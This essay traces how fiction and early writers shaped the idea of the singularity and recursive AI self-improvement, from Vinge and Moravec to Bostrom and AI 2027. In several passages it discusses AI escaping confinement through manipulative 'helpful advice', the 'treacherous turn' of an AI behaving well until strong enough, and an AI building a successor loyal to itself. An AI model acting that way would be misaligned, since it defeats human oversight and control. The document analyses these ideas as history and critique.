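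He found the word "singularity" a year later. In *Vernor Vinge*, a Lightspeed interview from some thirty years later, he recalled a 1982 panel at an artificial intelligence conference with Marvin Minsky and the science fiction writers Robert Sheckley and James Hogan. Vinge said there that whatever followed superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible", and as he spoke he thought this was a little like a black hole, which lets out only a few kinds of information. He considered the name his only real contribution, because the ideas behind it had been around since the 1950s.

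In January 1983 Vinge published the idea in "First Word", a short opinion column in the magazine *Omni*. He wrote that the singularity already troubled science fiction writers, and that a story set more than a century ahead could be intelligible only if something like a nuclear war held technology back in the meantime.

In his afterword to the 1984 edition of *True Names*, Minsky warned that it is risky to state a wish and leave a powerful servant to choose the means, and that the risk would be greatest with programs built to keep increasing their own abilities. This warning is much closer to Wiener's fables than to Vinge's claim about prediction. *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists the afterword among works on how hard it is to give machines the right goals. Minsky had written about self-improving machines in 1966, long before Vinge's story, so he can't have got the idea from it.

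*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) is a detective novel that follows Campbell's advice closely by never showing superhuman minds or confirming that any existed. Its characters own devices that can stop time inside a sphere for as long as the user likes. People who were inside one during a certain period in the twenty-third century come out to find the Earth empty. By the time of the murder, fifty million years have passed, and the survivors still disagree about whether humanity died, fell to invaders or turned itself into something greater. Those who entered their spheres last, just before everyone else vanished, have the most advanced technology, but even they don't know what happened next.

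In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge avoided the difficulty with what he told Lightspeed was a "magical assumption" that superhuman intelligence is impossible in certain parts of the galaxy. He could then set most of the story there and keep his characters understandable. Elsewhere in the galaxy, scientists unknowingly set off the Blight, which the *Vinge, Vernor* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes as an entity that destroys whole cultures. Vinge told Strange Horizons that readers of technically careful science fiction can often see where an author has put in such a device.

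He also said in that interview that people who think about technical progress mostly arrive at the singularity independently. At least one person, Julius Lukasiewicz, had reached the same conclusion about prediction before him. *AI Risk & Opportunity* reproduces a 1974 passage in which Lukasiewicz wrote that a "merely intelligent man" was unlikely to be able to predict the impact of an ultraintelligent machine. Lukasiewicz used Good's term and nearly repeated the opening sentence of Good's 1965 paper, so he evidently started from Good, and nothing in the passage refers to fiction. Campbell's letter explains how Vinge came to the idea, but others could reach it without the letter.

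### The paper for NASA

In March 1993, NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held a two-day symposium in Westlake, Ohio, on far-off technologies. The organisers explain in NASA's *Vision-21* (1993) that they chose main speakers who had worked in two different fields, and they describe Vinge as a mathematician, computer scientist and well-known science fiction writer. His fiction was therefore one reason he was invited to speak.

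In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

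Vinge gave four routes to superhuman intelligence. Researchers might build a computer that is awake and superhumanly intelligent. A large network might "wake up" together with its users. People and computers might become so closely connected that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three routes depend largely on hardware, and he based his predicted dates mainly on its steady improvement.

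Vinge had planned to write about the third route in 1962. He thought it much easier than building a mind from nothing, because in humans evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He suggested letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments, and he thought the internet was the form of amplification progressing fastest. He had hoped that amplification would also prove safer. An informal reviewer objected that it would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge agreed that a machine built from scratch might be kinder than a creature with our history of deadly competition.

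Whichever route comes first, Vinge expects the new minds to speed up progress and to create still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". Campbell's machines lacked this accelerating loop, and Vinge credits Good with the essence of the idea. But he complains that Good did not pursue its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. This is a fair criticism of the passage Vinge quotes, but not of Good, who had raised the possibility of human extermination in 1959 and, in 1970, had described a machine that replaces its own operators.

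Vinge also considered what would happen without a singularity. At a workshop in 1992, estimates of how far computers fell short of the human brain ranged from a factor of a thousand to a factor of ten billion. If the gap was ten billion, he wrote, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because people could not automate enough of the increasingly complicated design work. The result would be a golden age, but also an end to progress. In the formula E = a + (b × c), this is a case where better computers don't speed up design enough to offset its growing difficulty.

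Vinge cited his fellow novelists as evidence that the singularity was approaching, saying they "felt an opaque wall across the future". He wrote that they had once placed godlike beings millions of years ahead, but that their most careful extrapolations now led to the unknowable quite soon. He named no writer who reported this, so the evidence is mainly his own testimony. Novelists also have other reasons to avoid minds beyond human understanding, such as readers who want characters they can sympathise with.

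Nine of the thirty sources Vinge lists are fiction, including two works that Campbell had printed in *Analog*, Vinge's own "Bookworm, Run!" and Frank Herbert's *Dune*. The list includes none of Campbell's own stories. Vinge quotes I. J. Good to describe the loop of AI self-improvement.

### "Essential singularity"

Vinge found an earlier use of the word "singularity" in the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's tribute to John von Neumann, published in May 1958, the year after von Neumann's death. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them.

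In mathematics, a function behaves more erratically near an essential singularity than near a point where it simply becomes infinite. As *x* shrinks towards zero from above, 1/*x* grows without limit. The behaviour of *e* to the power 1/*x* depends on the direction of approach. It is about 22,000 at *x* = 0.1 and about 0.00005 at *x* = −0.1, and the gap widens as *x* gets closer to zero. Somebody who followed it from one side would not know what was happening on the other. Von Neumann and Ulam both knew this meaning, but Ulam was paraphrasing a conversation from memory, so the phrase "essential singularity" may be his, and either of them may have used it loosely.

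Vinge thought von Neumann was still talking about ordinary technical progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Von Neumann had said in 1949 that machines might produce more capable machines in an explosive process, but Ulam's report does not connect this idea with von Neumann's idea of a singularity. Vinge does not say that he took the word "singularity" from Ulam. He told Lightspeed that it came to him through the comparison with a black hole.

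### Why Vinge thought nobody could lock it up

The engineer Eric Drexler had argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them, or by building rules into them, and checking their results. Vinge answered by asking his audience to imagine being locked in a house, with little information from outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would get a year to think for every 32 seconds that pass outside. Over some years, he argued, the prisoner could think up "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

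However, a prisoner who has very little information about the lock or the masters will not necessarily learn more by thinking for a thousand years. The masters could also ask only narrow questions or run the prisoner more slowly.

Vinge would probably have answered such precautions with his argument from competition. He wrote that all advances in automation bring such economic or military advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". *Dune* has a law against machines that imitate the human mind, and Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that bans most machinery, but Vinge did not expect a real ban to hold. He thought competition would also defeat rules like Asimov's laws, because any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals. Cade had made nearly the same argument in 1966 about nations that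 limit what their machines may know. Neither man estimated how much the restrictions would reduce a machine's ability, and if the reduction were small, competitors would have little reason to drop the restrictions.

A prisoner who merely thinks fast is an example of what Vinge called "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would be a difference in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. According to *Vinge law*, the novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. This makes a fast mind fairly easy to write in fiction, but a mind that sees what the author could never see is much harder.

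### Building a mind and writing one

At the closing panel in Ohio, the moderator, Geoffrey Landis, asked how an intelligent being could design an algorithm more intelligent than itself. His question applied to engineers the objection Campbell had raised about authors. Vinge said nobody could do it if designing something meant understanding it as well as one understands a cabinet. But he added that programmers were already letting their tools generate partial solutions and keeping whatever worked, and that parents don't fully understand the children they produce.

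An author has to supply everything a character thinks, but an engineer only needs a way to tell whether one attempt works better than another. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the panel an example from robot vision. In the 1970s people wrote the programs by hand and always had to adjust a few settings at the end. By 1993 the best programs had thousands of settings, all of which another program adjusted by trial. So even if the first step of Vinge's argument is true, it does not rule out building a greater mind. It does suggest that the builders may understand what they have made no better than F-2 understood the white sphere, the hostile machine it built before the golden one.

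### Can nobody predict anything?

*Vinge law* answers the second step with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Nobody could predict Deep Blue's exact moves without being able to play as well as it did, but a much weaker player could confidently predict that it would win. Chess ratings turn such forecasts into numbers. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should average about 0.91 points a game, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. Calculating this doesn't require understanding any of the moves.

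The forecast is possible because everyone knows Deep Blue's goal. F-2 did not know what the white sphere wanted, so it could have predicted nothing useful even if it had been certain the sphere would succeed. Knowing a greater mind's goals lets a forecaster predict much more about the results.

Moravec's paper for the symposium, "Pigs in Cyberspace", forecasts the period that Vinge had called unknowable. He cites a physicist's calculation that a hydrogen atom could store at most about a megabyte, a limit that would hold whatever a machine's goals or intelligence. He also predicts that machines will spread through space and compete, because the organisations that expand the most will dominate. On the panel, the virtual reality pioneer Myron Krueger disagreed, saying he suspected that computers would cooperate and then stagnate unless people programmed them to compete. Both men could reason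 about the future of greater minds without knowing their thoughts, but they reached opposite conclusions, which gives some support to Vinge's view that the period is unknowable.

Vinge too made predictions about what would follow the singularity, even though he had called it a point where "our models must be discarded". He predicted that strongly superhuman minds would exchange far more information than speech can carry, and that pieces of a self could be copied and merged. His comparison with a black hole is also weaker than it sounds, because an outside observer can measure a black hole's mass, electric charge and spin. The observer can't use those measurements to work out what fell in, but can use them to predict how the black hole will move a nearby star.

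Vinge would reply that he was making a stronger point about understanding. He told Lightspeed that Mark Twain, brought forward to the present, would understand our world within a day or two, while nobody could ever explain it to a goldfish. Deep Blue doesn't settle this, since grandmasters could study its moves afterwards and see why they worked. The disagreement is over whether people are like Twain or like the goldfish. Moravec told the panel that people can handle almost arbitrarily big problems with enough paper and sharp pencils, and that time is what limits them. If he is right, the goldfish is a poor comparison because it can't write anything down, though an explanation that took ten thousand years to read would still be of little use.

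A friend of Vinge's in robotics raised a different objection, that the future would not be unintelligible to someone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence". Vinge accepted this for people who amplified their own minds, which was the future he had wanted to write about in high school. He thought that future would still be unintelligible to everyone who stayed as they were.

By 2005 Vinge was putting the claim more cautiously. In his notes for *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, given at a computing conference, he called what comes after the singularity "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than earlier advances. Unlike the stronger version, this claim leaves room for trying to influence the outcome. If people could predict nothing at all, they would have no reason to think that giving a machine good aims was better than giving it bad ones. Vinge had never gone that far in practice.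 In 1993 he compared humanity to someone about to start an avalanche, who can choose where to push, though the right choice may not be clear.

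## Singularity writers and their use of fiction, 1979–2014

In 1979 *Analog*, the magazine Campbell had edited, published a factual article by Hans Moravec, the roboticist who would join Vinge on the panel in Ohio fourteen years later. Moravec forecast that machines would redesign themselves and surpass people. Over the next decades he and other non-fiction writers tried to support the idea with biology, hardware prices and equations. Some of them also used stories, though rarely as a source for the self-improvement loop itself.

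### Moravec in *Analog*

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) argued that computers were bad at seeing and at common sense mainly because they were far too slow. He used human vision to estimate how much faster the brain was. The eye handles about ten images a second, and he estimated that the brain applies about a thousand simple operations to each, such as picking out edges, for a total of 10,000 whole-image operations a second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI research, needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so the brain was about 1.6 million times faster. Moravec reduced the figure to 100,000 because a computer could skip operations it did not need. He thought the hardware to match a human being could exist in ten years, at about the price of a medium-large computer.

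Moravec described the loop twice in the article. On a small scale, faster computers would run better programming tools, and the gains "would improve the very systems being used". Later, machines as clever as people would work as programmers and engineers on their own software and hardware, making each generation smarter and cheaper than the last. This is full recursive self-improvement, with no need for human guesses. Moravec did not say how long each generation would take, so he did not show that the process would lead to an intelligence explosion.

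He argued that intelligence cannot be very hard to build, mainly because it evolved independently in octopuses, birds and mammals. This is a reasonable argument for expecting machines to reach the human level, but it doesn't show whether the tenth redesign will be as easy as the first.

Moravec cites sources on squid, whales and memory chips, but no fiction. His article resembles "The Last Evolution" in places, though the similarities are weak evidence that he drew on it. Roal calls man a parasite on machines, and Moravec expects the human part of a mixed society in space to become "a parasitic drag", but "parasite" is an obvious word for someone who lives off the work of others. Moravec also lists invasion from the stars among the dangers that a more capable culture could survive, but a writer for *Analog* could easily have thought of invaders without the 1932 story. Vinge cannot have suggested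 the loop to him through the 1983 column or the 1993 paper, because Moravec's article came first. Their contact is documented later, and Moravec's website has a copy of Vinge's 1993 paper, *Technological Singularity*.

Moravec did name one fictional inspiration. Platt reports in *Superhumanism* (1995) that Moravec wanted to be Superman as a boy, decided this was impractical, and settled on Lex Luthor, the villain who has no superpowers but is almost Superman's equal. This may help explain his ambition. He seems to have reached one of his best-known ideas by arguing with a schoolmate who said no machine could be truly human. Moravec asked what would happen if someone replaced a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts. In the *Analog* article, a surgeon moves a conscious patient's mind into a computer in much this way.

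Moravec also argued that people must hurry towards intelligent machines, even though the machines threaten them, because only a very capable culture will survive the next deadly virus or asteroid. *AI Risk & Opportunity* dates this argument to his book *Mind Children* (1988), but he had already made it, in much the same words, in his 1979 article for the science fiction magazine *Analog*.

Moravec told Platt that his forecasts of the 1970s had been too optimistic, and that he had since collected 100 data points on the progress of computers. Kirkus Reviews quotes the prediction in *Mind Children* (1988) that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years. The interviewer in Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998) complained that human-level robots were still forty years away, just as they had been in 1988. Moravec's hardware forecasts have been more accurate. In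 *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected cheap machines to have the necessary power in the 2020s. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026) calls his 1988 price forecast, about ten trillion operations a second for $1,000 by the 2030s, "remarkably accurate". Stories can't be scored in this way, but a correct forecast of hardware prices doesn't test whether machines will redesign themselves.

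### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff attended the Dartmouth meeting of 1956, as Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026) recounts, and in 1960 he invented algorithmic probability, a mathematical theory of prediction. His *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) listed milestones on the way to a machine many times as capable as all computer scientists together. One was a machine that could usefully work on improving itself. He acknowledged that Newell and Simon had not got their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and that Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had succeeded in several fields but had not found good rules of thumb for itself.

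Solomonoff then asked what would happen once a machine could do a computer scientist's job. Let *c* be the size of the research community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. *R* is the yearly spending on machine researchers, and *t* is time in years. He wrote two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

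The first says that money buys researchers, and buys more of them as computers get cheaper. The second says that computers get cheaper faster when more researchers are working on them. Solomonoff chose A = 0.1733, so that the human community alone would halve the price every four years. Together the equations give:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because growth depends on *c* squared, each doubling of the community takes less time than the last, and *c* becomes infinite at a definite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". If growth were proportional to *c*, the community would double at regular intervals.

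| Yearly spending, as a share of what a machine community equal to the human one costs at the start | Years to infinity |
|---|---|
| All of it (R = 1) | 4.62 |
| A tenth (R = 0.1) | 11.11 |
| A hundredth (R = 0.01) | 21.51 |

An exact solution gives about a tenth of a year less in each row. Cutting the spending to a hundredth delays the infinity point by only about 17 years. In the middle case, the community takes a little over five years to double. It reaches ten times its original size just before the tenth year, a hundred times about a year later, and the infinity point six weeks after that.

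Solomonoff based the middle case on a guess about hardware prices. In 1985 the hardware to match one brain might cost $10 million, so 10,000 machines would cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about $100 million after forty years, and an annual budget of $10 million would be a tenth of that. Growth would therefore start around 2025 and capability would reach infinity around 2036, provided that someone had written the software by then.

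Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity that his equations produced. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations are breaking down, and he claimed only that a hundredfold growth in eleven years was very likely. Chalmers calls this part of the argument a population explosion. The term is apt because the equations include the number of researchers but not any increase in each one's intelligence.

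The second equation is the doubtful one because it assumes that twice as many researchers will always cut prices twice as fast. If each halving of the price instead makes the next halving twice as hard, the infinity disappears. With the same tenth of the cost spent each year, the community eventually settles into doubling about every five years. Solomonoff cited no fiction, and unlike the stories, his article contains an assumption written plainly enough for a reader to change it and work out the consequences.

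### Kurzweil's curves and the Extropians

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had built a reading machine for blind people, introduced the singularity to a much larger audience with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, from the electromechanical calculators of around 1900 to modern chips. He used a logarithmic scale, on which steady percentage growth forms a straight line. His points curve upwards, which means the growth rate was itself increasing. He extended the curve and predicted the singularity for 2045.

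Extending the curve past its last data point assumes that the trend will continue. People did the designing throughout the twentieth century, with increasing help from computers, so the curve can't show how progress would change if machines took over the work. It also can't show whether progress would reach a limit soon after the last point.

Kurzweil did acknowledge fiction in the prologue to the 2005 book, where he recalls reading the Tom Swift Jr. adventures, about a young inventor, as a boy and learning from them that the right idea can overcome any problem. Like Minsky's tribute to Asimov, the recollection explains why he took up his work more than it explains his conclusions.

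Kurzweil also wrote some fiction. In his 1999 book he converses with an imaginary woman from the future. The reviewer for F&SF, which had challenged *Astounding* fifty years earlier, noticed that by the final chapter she is using only a tiny fraction of her mind and simplifying everything so that Kurzweil can follow. She is a superhuman in disguise, which Vinge had listed as one way to write such characters. The reviewer thought that science fiction readers would already know much of the book's material, such as uploaded minds and virtual reality, but that fiction had done less with quantum computing and evolutionary algorithms.

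The Extropians, a movement that began in California in the late 1980s, wanted technology to extend human life and intelligence without limit. They named themselves after "extropy", their term for the opposite of entropy. They started a mailing list in 1991, and *AI Risk & Opportunity* says the list hosted hundreds of discussions whose ideas Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and others later developed in public.

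The mailing list's early discussions might show how a story became an argument, but members had agreed to keep them private, and the public archive begins only in 1996. One post in the archive, *Robots Rising*, relays Moravec's forecasts about robots. Below them is a list of "useless hypotheses" that includes consciousness, phlogiston and "malevolent AI". At least one person on the mailing list therefore thought it a waste of time to consider the danger that AI safety researchers now study.

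### Yudkowsky against fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who joined the Extropians' list in the 1990s, credits Vinge with introducing him to the singularity. He read *True Names and Other Dangers* as a teenager, and his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity" quotes the book's commentary, in which Vinge reports Campbell's rejection letter. Blair had quoted the same passage a few years earlier in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*. The documented link from Campbell to Yudkowsky is therefore Campbell's opinion about which characters an author can write, rather than his fiction about self-designing machines.

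Yudkowsky became one of the sharpest critics of arguing from fiction. LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence* traces his name for this mistake to a 2003 talk, and he explained it fully in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He complained that more than half the time, people hearing about advanced AI for the first time brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

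Yudkowsky's first objection to treating stories as forecasts is that a novelist has to choose one outcome, while a forecaster can divide belief among several or say "I don't know". He parodies a story that tries to do the same, with a hero whose weapon is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and an iron crowbar with 20 per cent. Adding details also makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true. Ten independent details, each with an even chance of being right, have about a one in a thousand chance of all being right.

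Writers also choose outcomes to suit the plot. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom, who asked in 2002 when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, with no warning and no successor. Bostrom's point was that this may be more likely than a successful defence against robot soldiers but would be less fun to watch.

He thinks fiction does more of its damage before anyone weighs the evidence. He measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Picking out a scenario as detailed as *The Matrix* might take 100 bits. After 98 bits, it would be one of four remaining candidates, and only then worth discussing. A film puts the scenario at the front of the discussion with no evidence, and even someone who rejects it has spent time thinking about robot armies instead of other kinds of machine.

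Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Somebody had argued that Vinge didn't expect brain-computer links to increase intelligence much, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in *Marooned in Realtime*, isn't very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of someone who didn't exist. He still thinks the way Vinge wrote the character may be slight evidence of what Vinge believed.

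"The Last Evolution" shows why a story makes a poor statistical sample. F-2 builds two beings of force, one hostile and one gentle. A reader who treated them as data would put the risk of a hostile successor at 50 per cent, but Campbell presumably included one to frighten the reader and the other to win the war.

People can still find a possibility in a story and then argue for it separately. Yudkowsky's history suggests this can happen, although the passage that impressed him was Vinge's argument, not one of his plots. By 2013 Yudkowsky was asking how much more design ability a mind gains by using what it has to improve itself, and looking for evidence in human evolution and the history of computer hardware.

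Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, opened *Superintelligence* (2014) with a fable. Some sparrows decide to raise an owl as a servant, and most fly off to look for an egg before any of them has worked out how to tame an owl. Bostrom leaves the fable unfinished, so readers can't mistake its outcome for evidence. He bases his argument on a ratio, in which the speed of a system's improvement equals the design effort applied to it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once a machine supplies most of the effort, the effort grows as the machine improves, but an intelligence explosion still requires the effort to grow faster than the difficulty, a condition Good had not stated.

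*AI Risk & Opportunity* applies terms from Bostrom's book to older fiction. It describes the program in Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* as making a "treacherous turn", Bostrom's term for what happens when a machine behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop doing so. Muehlhauser, who compiled the timeline, made this comparison in 2012, before the book was published. The comparison does not establish whether Bostrom had read the novel.

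### "Rapture of the nerds"

Other critics thought the singularity resembled religious ideas much older than the pulps. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec and Kurzweil repeat the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In those writings, believers feel out of place in a corrupt world, expect it to end soon, and look forward to a new one where they will have perfect bodies. In Moravec and Kurzweil's version, uploaded minds live in computers.

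Moravec partly agreed. He told Platt that his ideas about resurrection, in which future machines could reconstruct everyone who had ever lived, were "in some ways" like those of early theologians. But he was raised Catholic, rebelled as a teenager and married a biblical scholar, so he may have noticed the likeness later rather than taken the idea from theology. Geraci's comparison also fits some writers much better than others. Solomonoff's article and Good's papers, for example, contain no promise of eternal life.

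The comparison with religion is weakest for the self-improvement loop. Platt, who also wrote science fiction, remarked that in Moravec's scheme people create god version 1.0, which then builds its own enhancements. Such a god differs from the God of the Bible, who does not need improvement. Religion may help to explain why people hope for uploading, but it poorly explains the claim that each improved designer can design a better one.

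The phrase "rapture of the nerds" is a joking version of Geraci's point. Some evangelical Christians believe in a rapture, when God will suddenly carry the faithful up to heaven. The phrase is usually credited to Ken MacLeod, whose novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) has a version of it. Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used it as the title of a comic novel in 2012. All three write science fiction, so some of the best-known mockery of the singularity came from the genre that had made it popular.

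Defenders of the singularity can correctly reply that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Solomonoff's equations have the same solution whether scripture or *Amazing Stories* inspired him. Calling the singularity a religion or a science fiction plot therefore doesn't refute it.

The reply does not explain why this possibility received so much attention and others so little. A story about a machine that stops improving after three redesigns would be dull, so magazines would seldom print it, however likely that outcome was. Readers who learned about self-improving machines from fiction would have met many that take over and very few that get slightly better and stop, so they should be suspicious of a feeling that the explosion is the natural outcome. Some people have never examined the argument, and a film is their only reason for believing in the danger or laughing at it. Realizing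 that should make them less sure.

### How Campbell became a forerunner

Good, Moravec and Solomonoff didn't cite "The Last Evolution", and Vinge left it off his 1993 list of sources. Nobody had renewed the American copyright on Campbell's story, and it began to appear in discussions of the singularity once Project Gutenberg had put it online for free. The post *John W Campbell, Jr's "The Last Evolution" (short story, singularity, free)* (2009) links to that text and to an audio version. Chalmers published his footnote the next year. The timing only suggests a connection, since there is no sign that he had seen the post and he could have found the story in an old anthology.

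A commenter on the post thought that the beings of force were "implicit in the gradual self-improvement of the robots" even without the alien invasion. Little in Campbell's text supports this, since the machines built F-1 only when the Outsiders attacked. Someone who already knows about recursive self-improvement can easily read more of it into the story than Campbell put there.

In response to Chalmers, Broderick (2012) objected that writers on the subject often deny the novelist Vinge due priority by citing von Neumann's conversation with Ulam. He thought Chalmers had done this too, even while acknowledging Campbell.

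*AI Risk & Opportunity*, also from 2012, mentions Campbell only in a "see also" note under Butler's 1863 letter and credits the intelligence explosion to Good's 1959 lecture. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) begin their list of predecessors with Turing in 1950. The credit to Good is fair, since Campbell never suggested that each redesign would come faster than the last. But Muehlhauser meant *AI Risk & Opportunity* to record new ideas, and left out *The Terminator* because he could think of none in it. Butler's machines never design anything, so by that standard Campbell deserved more than a cross-reference under Butler's letter.

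Muehlhauser's method also favours agreement. When one reader accused him of cherry-picking, he replied by asking who had criticised the idea before 1993. Few people argue against a claim that hardly anyone has heard of, although the editor who added a doubtful note to Good's 1962 essay did. In 2012 another reader urged him to mention that Vinge was a professor of computer science as well as a novelist, because people dismissed the whole subject as science fiction. Writers who wanted researchers to take them seriously thus had a reason to say little about stories, which makes their silence weaker evidence.

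A later summary on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, says it is based on Muehlhauser's work but gives Campbell a larger part. It says that science fiction writers "picked up" Butler's idea, most notably Čapek in *R.U.R.* and Campbell in "The Last Evolution" and "The Machine". Muehlhauser's timeline doesn't mention "The Machine", and his "see also" had only grouped the works together. The summary instead claims, without new evidence, that Campbell got the idea from Butler. It also says, again without new evidence, that Good "based his work" on von Neumann's speculations, which Muehlhauser had called a precursor.

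Campbell therefore seems to be counted among the forerunners because people later noticed a resemblance. The resemblance is a good one, since few early stories have a chain of machines that each build a better one, and Campbell's is short, free to read and old. To show that the story influenced later writers, someone would have to identify one who had read it, and so far no one has. Later writers could certainly have found it, since *Amazing* reprinted it in March 1961 and it later appeared in anthologies. But Good had described the intelligence explosion at IBM almost two years before that reprint, so he could not have got the idea from it.

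## Stories and AI research, 2015–2026

Most of what AI researchers have said about the fiction they read comes from tributes and interviews that a few famous researchers gave many years later. Wiscomb (2021), in *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, observed that literary scholars had studied how fiction portrays AI and what machines write, but had seldom asked how reading affected the scientists. Wiscomb studied Herbert Simon's papers and argued that literature influenced Simon's life and work. This does not show what ordinary researchers read.

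### Twenty researchers and their books

For *What AI researchers read* (2022), Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in Britain about what they read for pleasure and combined the answers with published evidence. They found that literature plays a role in six areas: research focus, career choice, community formation, science communication, thinking about ethics, and imagining the societies that the research might lead to.

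Fiction could influence what researchers choose to study, but the examples of this are modest. *Tell me what you read (or watch)* (Dillon, 2022) describes a researcher on network technology who said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had made his team think about a cooler interface but had not given them their research ideas. A survey that asked only about science fiction would have missed another researcher's example. She worked on computers that respond to emotion, and thought Agatha Christie's books had improved her understanding of human behaviour.

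Asimov's robot stories made one interviewee want to become an expert in robot minds, "the real Susan Calvin". As with Minsky, fiction gave the interviewee a reason to enter the field. Researchers can also come to science fiction through their work. A major research centre had named two communal areas after Asimov and the novelist Iain M. Banks, and one researcher took this as a signal that she ought to read them. She was already working in AI, but an interviewer who later saw Banks's novels on her shelves could easily assume that they had led her into the field.

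Dillon writes that claims of direct influence are very rare and often turn out to be false or less clear than they seem. For example, Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, not in a story, as people say. Clarke's fiction did lead Minsky to spend six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, trying and failing to design a pulley that would haul things into space. This influence was more specific than the one Minsky acknowledged from Asimov, but it was unrelated to AI.

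None of the examples in Dillon's summary concerns a machine that designs a better machine. This is only weak evidence that such influence is rare, because the study was a pilot with twenty people from one country. Even if 14 per cent of all researchers had been influenced in this way, a random sample of twenty would have about a one in twenty chance of including none of them. Dillon's summary also appeared in August 2022, before AI companies were publishing figures on how much of their research AI does, and people at those companies might answer the same questions differently now.

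McCarty, who edits the journal that published the study, thought the subject went beyond individual biographies. He cited the AI researcher Hector Levesque, who had defined AI as what computers do in the movies, and thought Levesque was quite serious. If Levesque is right, films supply some of the field's goals, and asking what a particular person read would reveal little of that influence.

### Wilks on Bostrom and HAL

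In his 2019 lecture, Wilks, a veteran AI researcher, made the stronger claim that science fiction had helped to motivate Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He admitted that Bostrom mentions no science fiction when predicting a treacherous turn, but found it hard not to see HAL, the computer in *2001*, behind the prediction. His evidence was that HAL is the only one of its kind, is good at everything, and has a fixed goal that its passengers do not know about.

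The likeness is loose, because in Clarke's novel HAL breaks down under conflicting orders rather than waiting until it is strong enough to attack. Bostrom could also have reached his prediction by asking what any agent with unpopular goals would do while others could still stop it. Wilks may be right about Bostrom's tastes, but he offers only a resemblance as evidence and needs a statement from Bostrom.

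Wilks's other objections don't depend on where the idea came from. Bostrom expects a single superintelligence to take control, and Wilks points out that it would have to avoid creating others in case they turned on it. He regards this as science fiction about children who kill their parents. The problem is also a real difficulty for the self-improvement loop, and it stops the loop in Hamilton's "The Metal Giants".

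Wilks called Bostrom's ratio of design effort to difficulty "decorative" mathematics, more like a copy of Ohm's law for electric circuits than something anyone could calculate. This was fair in 2019, though economists have since tried to measure comparable quantities very roughly. Wilks also objected that Bostrom put goals at the centre of AI just when the field had turned to statistical learning from large amounts of data. That objection has aged badly, because such learning later produced agents, programs that carry out long tasks for people. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any given time in August 2026.

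Wilks himself worried that AI could make existing dangers "faster, cheaper, and more deadly", a phrase he quoted from Edward Geist. Geist had written in 2017 that AI could therefore threaten our survival without being smarter than humans.

### Stories with dates and footnotes

In 2025 some of the people who warn about self-improving AI wrote fiction about it. They wrote scenarios, a form that narrates one possible future and presents arguments for taking it seriously.

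*AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems each do more of the research needed to build the next. In early 2026 OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50 per cent faster than they would without AI. By September 2027 they improve about fifty times as fast, despite a shortage of computing power for experiments. The story has two endings. In one, machines kill humanity in 2030, and in the other, the developers slow down and keep control.

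In *AI 2027*, a system called Agent-4 has the job of building its successor, Agent-5. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) quotes a passage in which Agent-4 must first solve "its own alignment problem", which is how to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4. F-2 had the same problem with the white sphere in Campbell's "The Last Evolution". The idea in *AI 2027* could have come without Campbell, though, from supposing that a machine that builds machines worries about its creations as human developers do.

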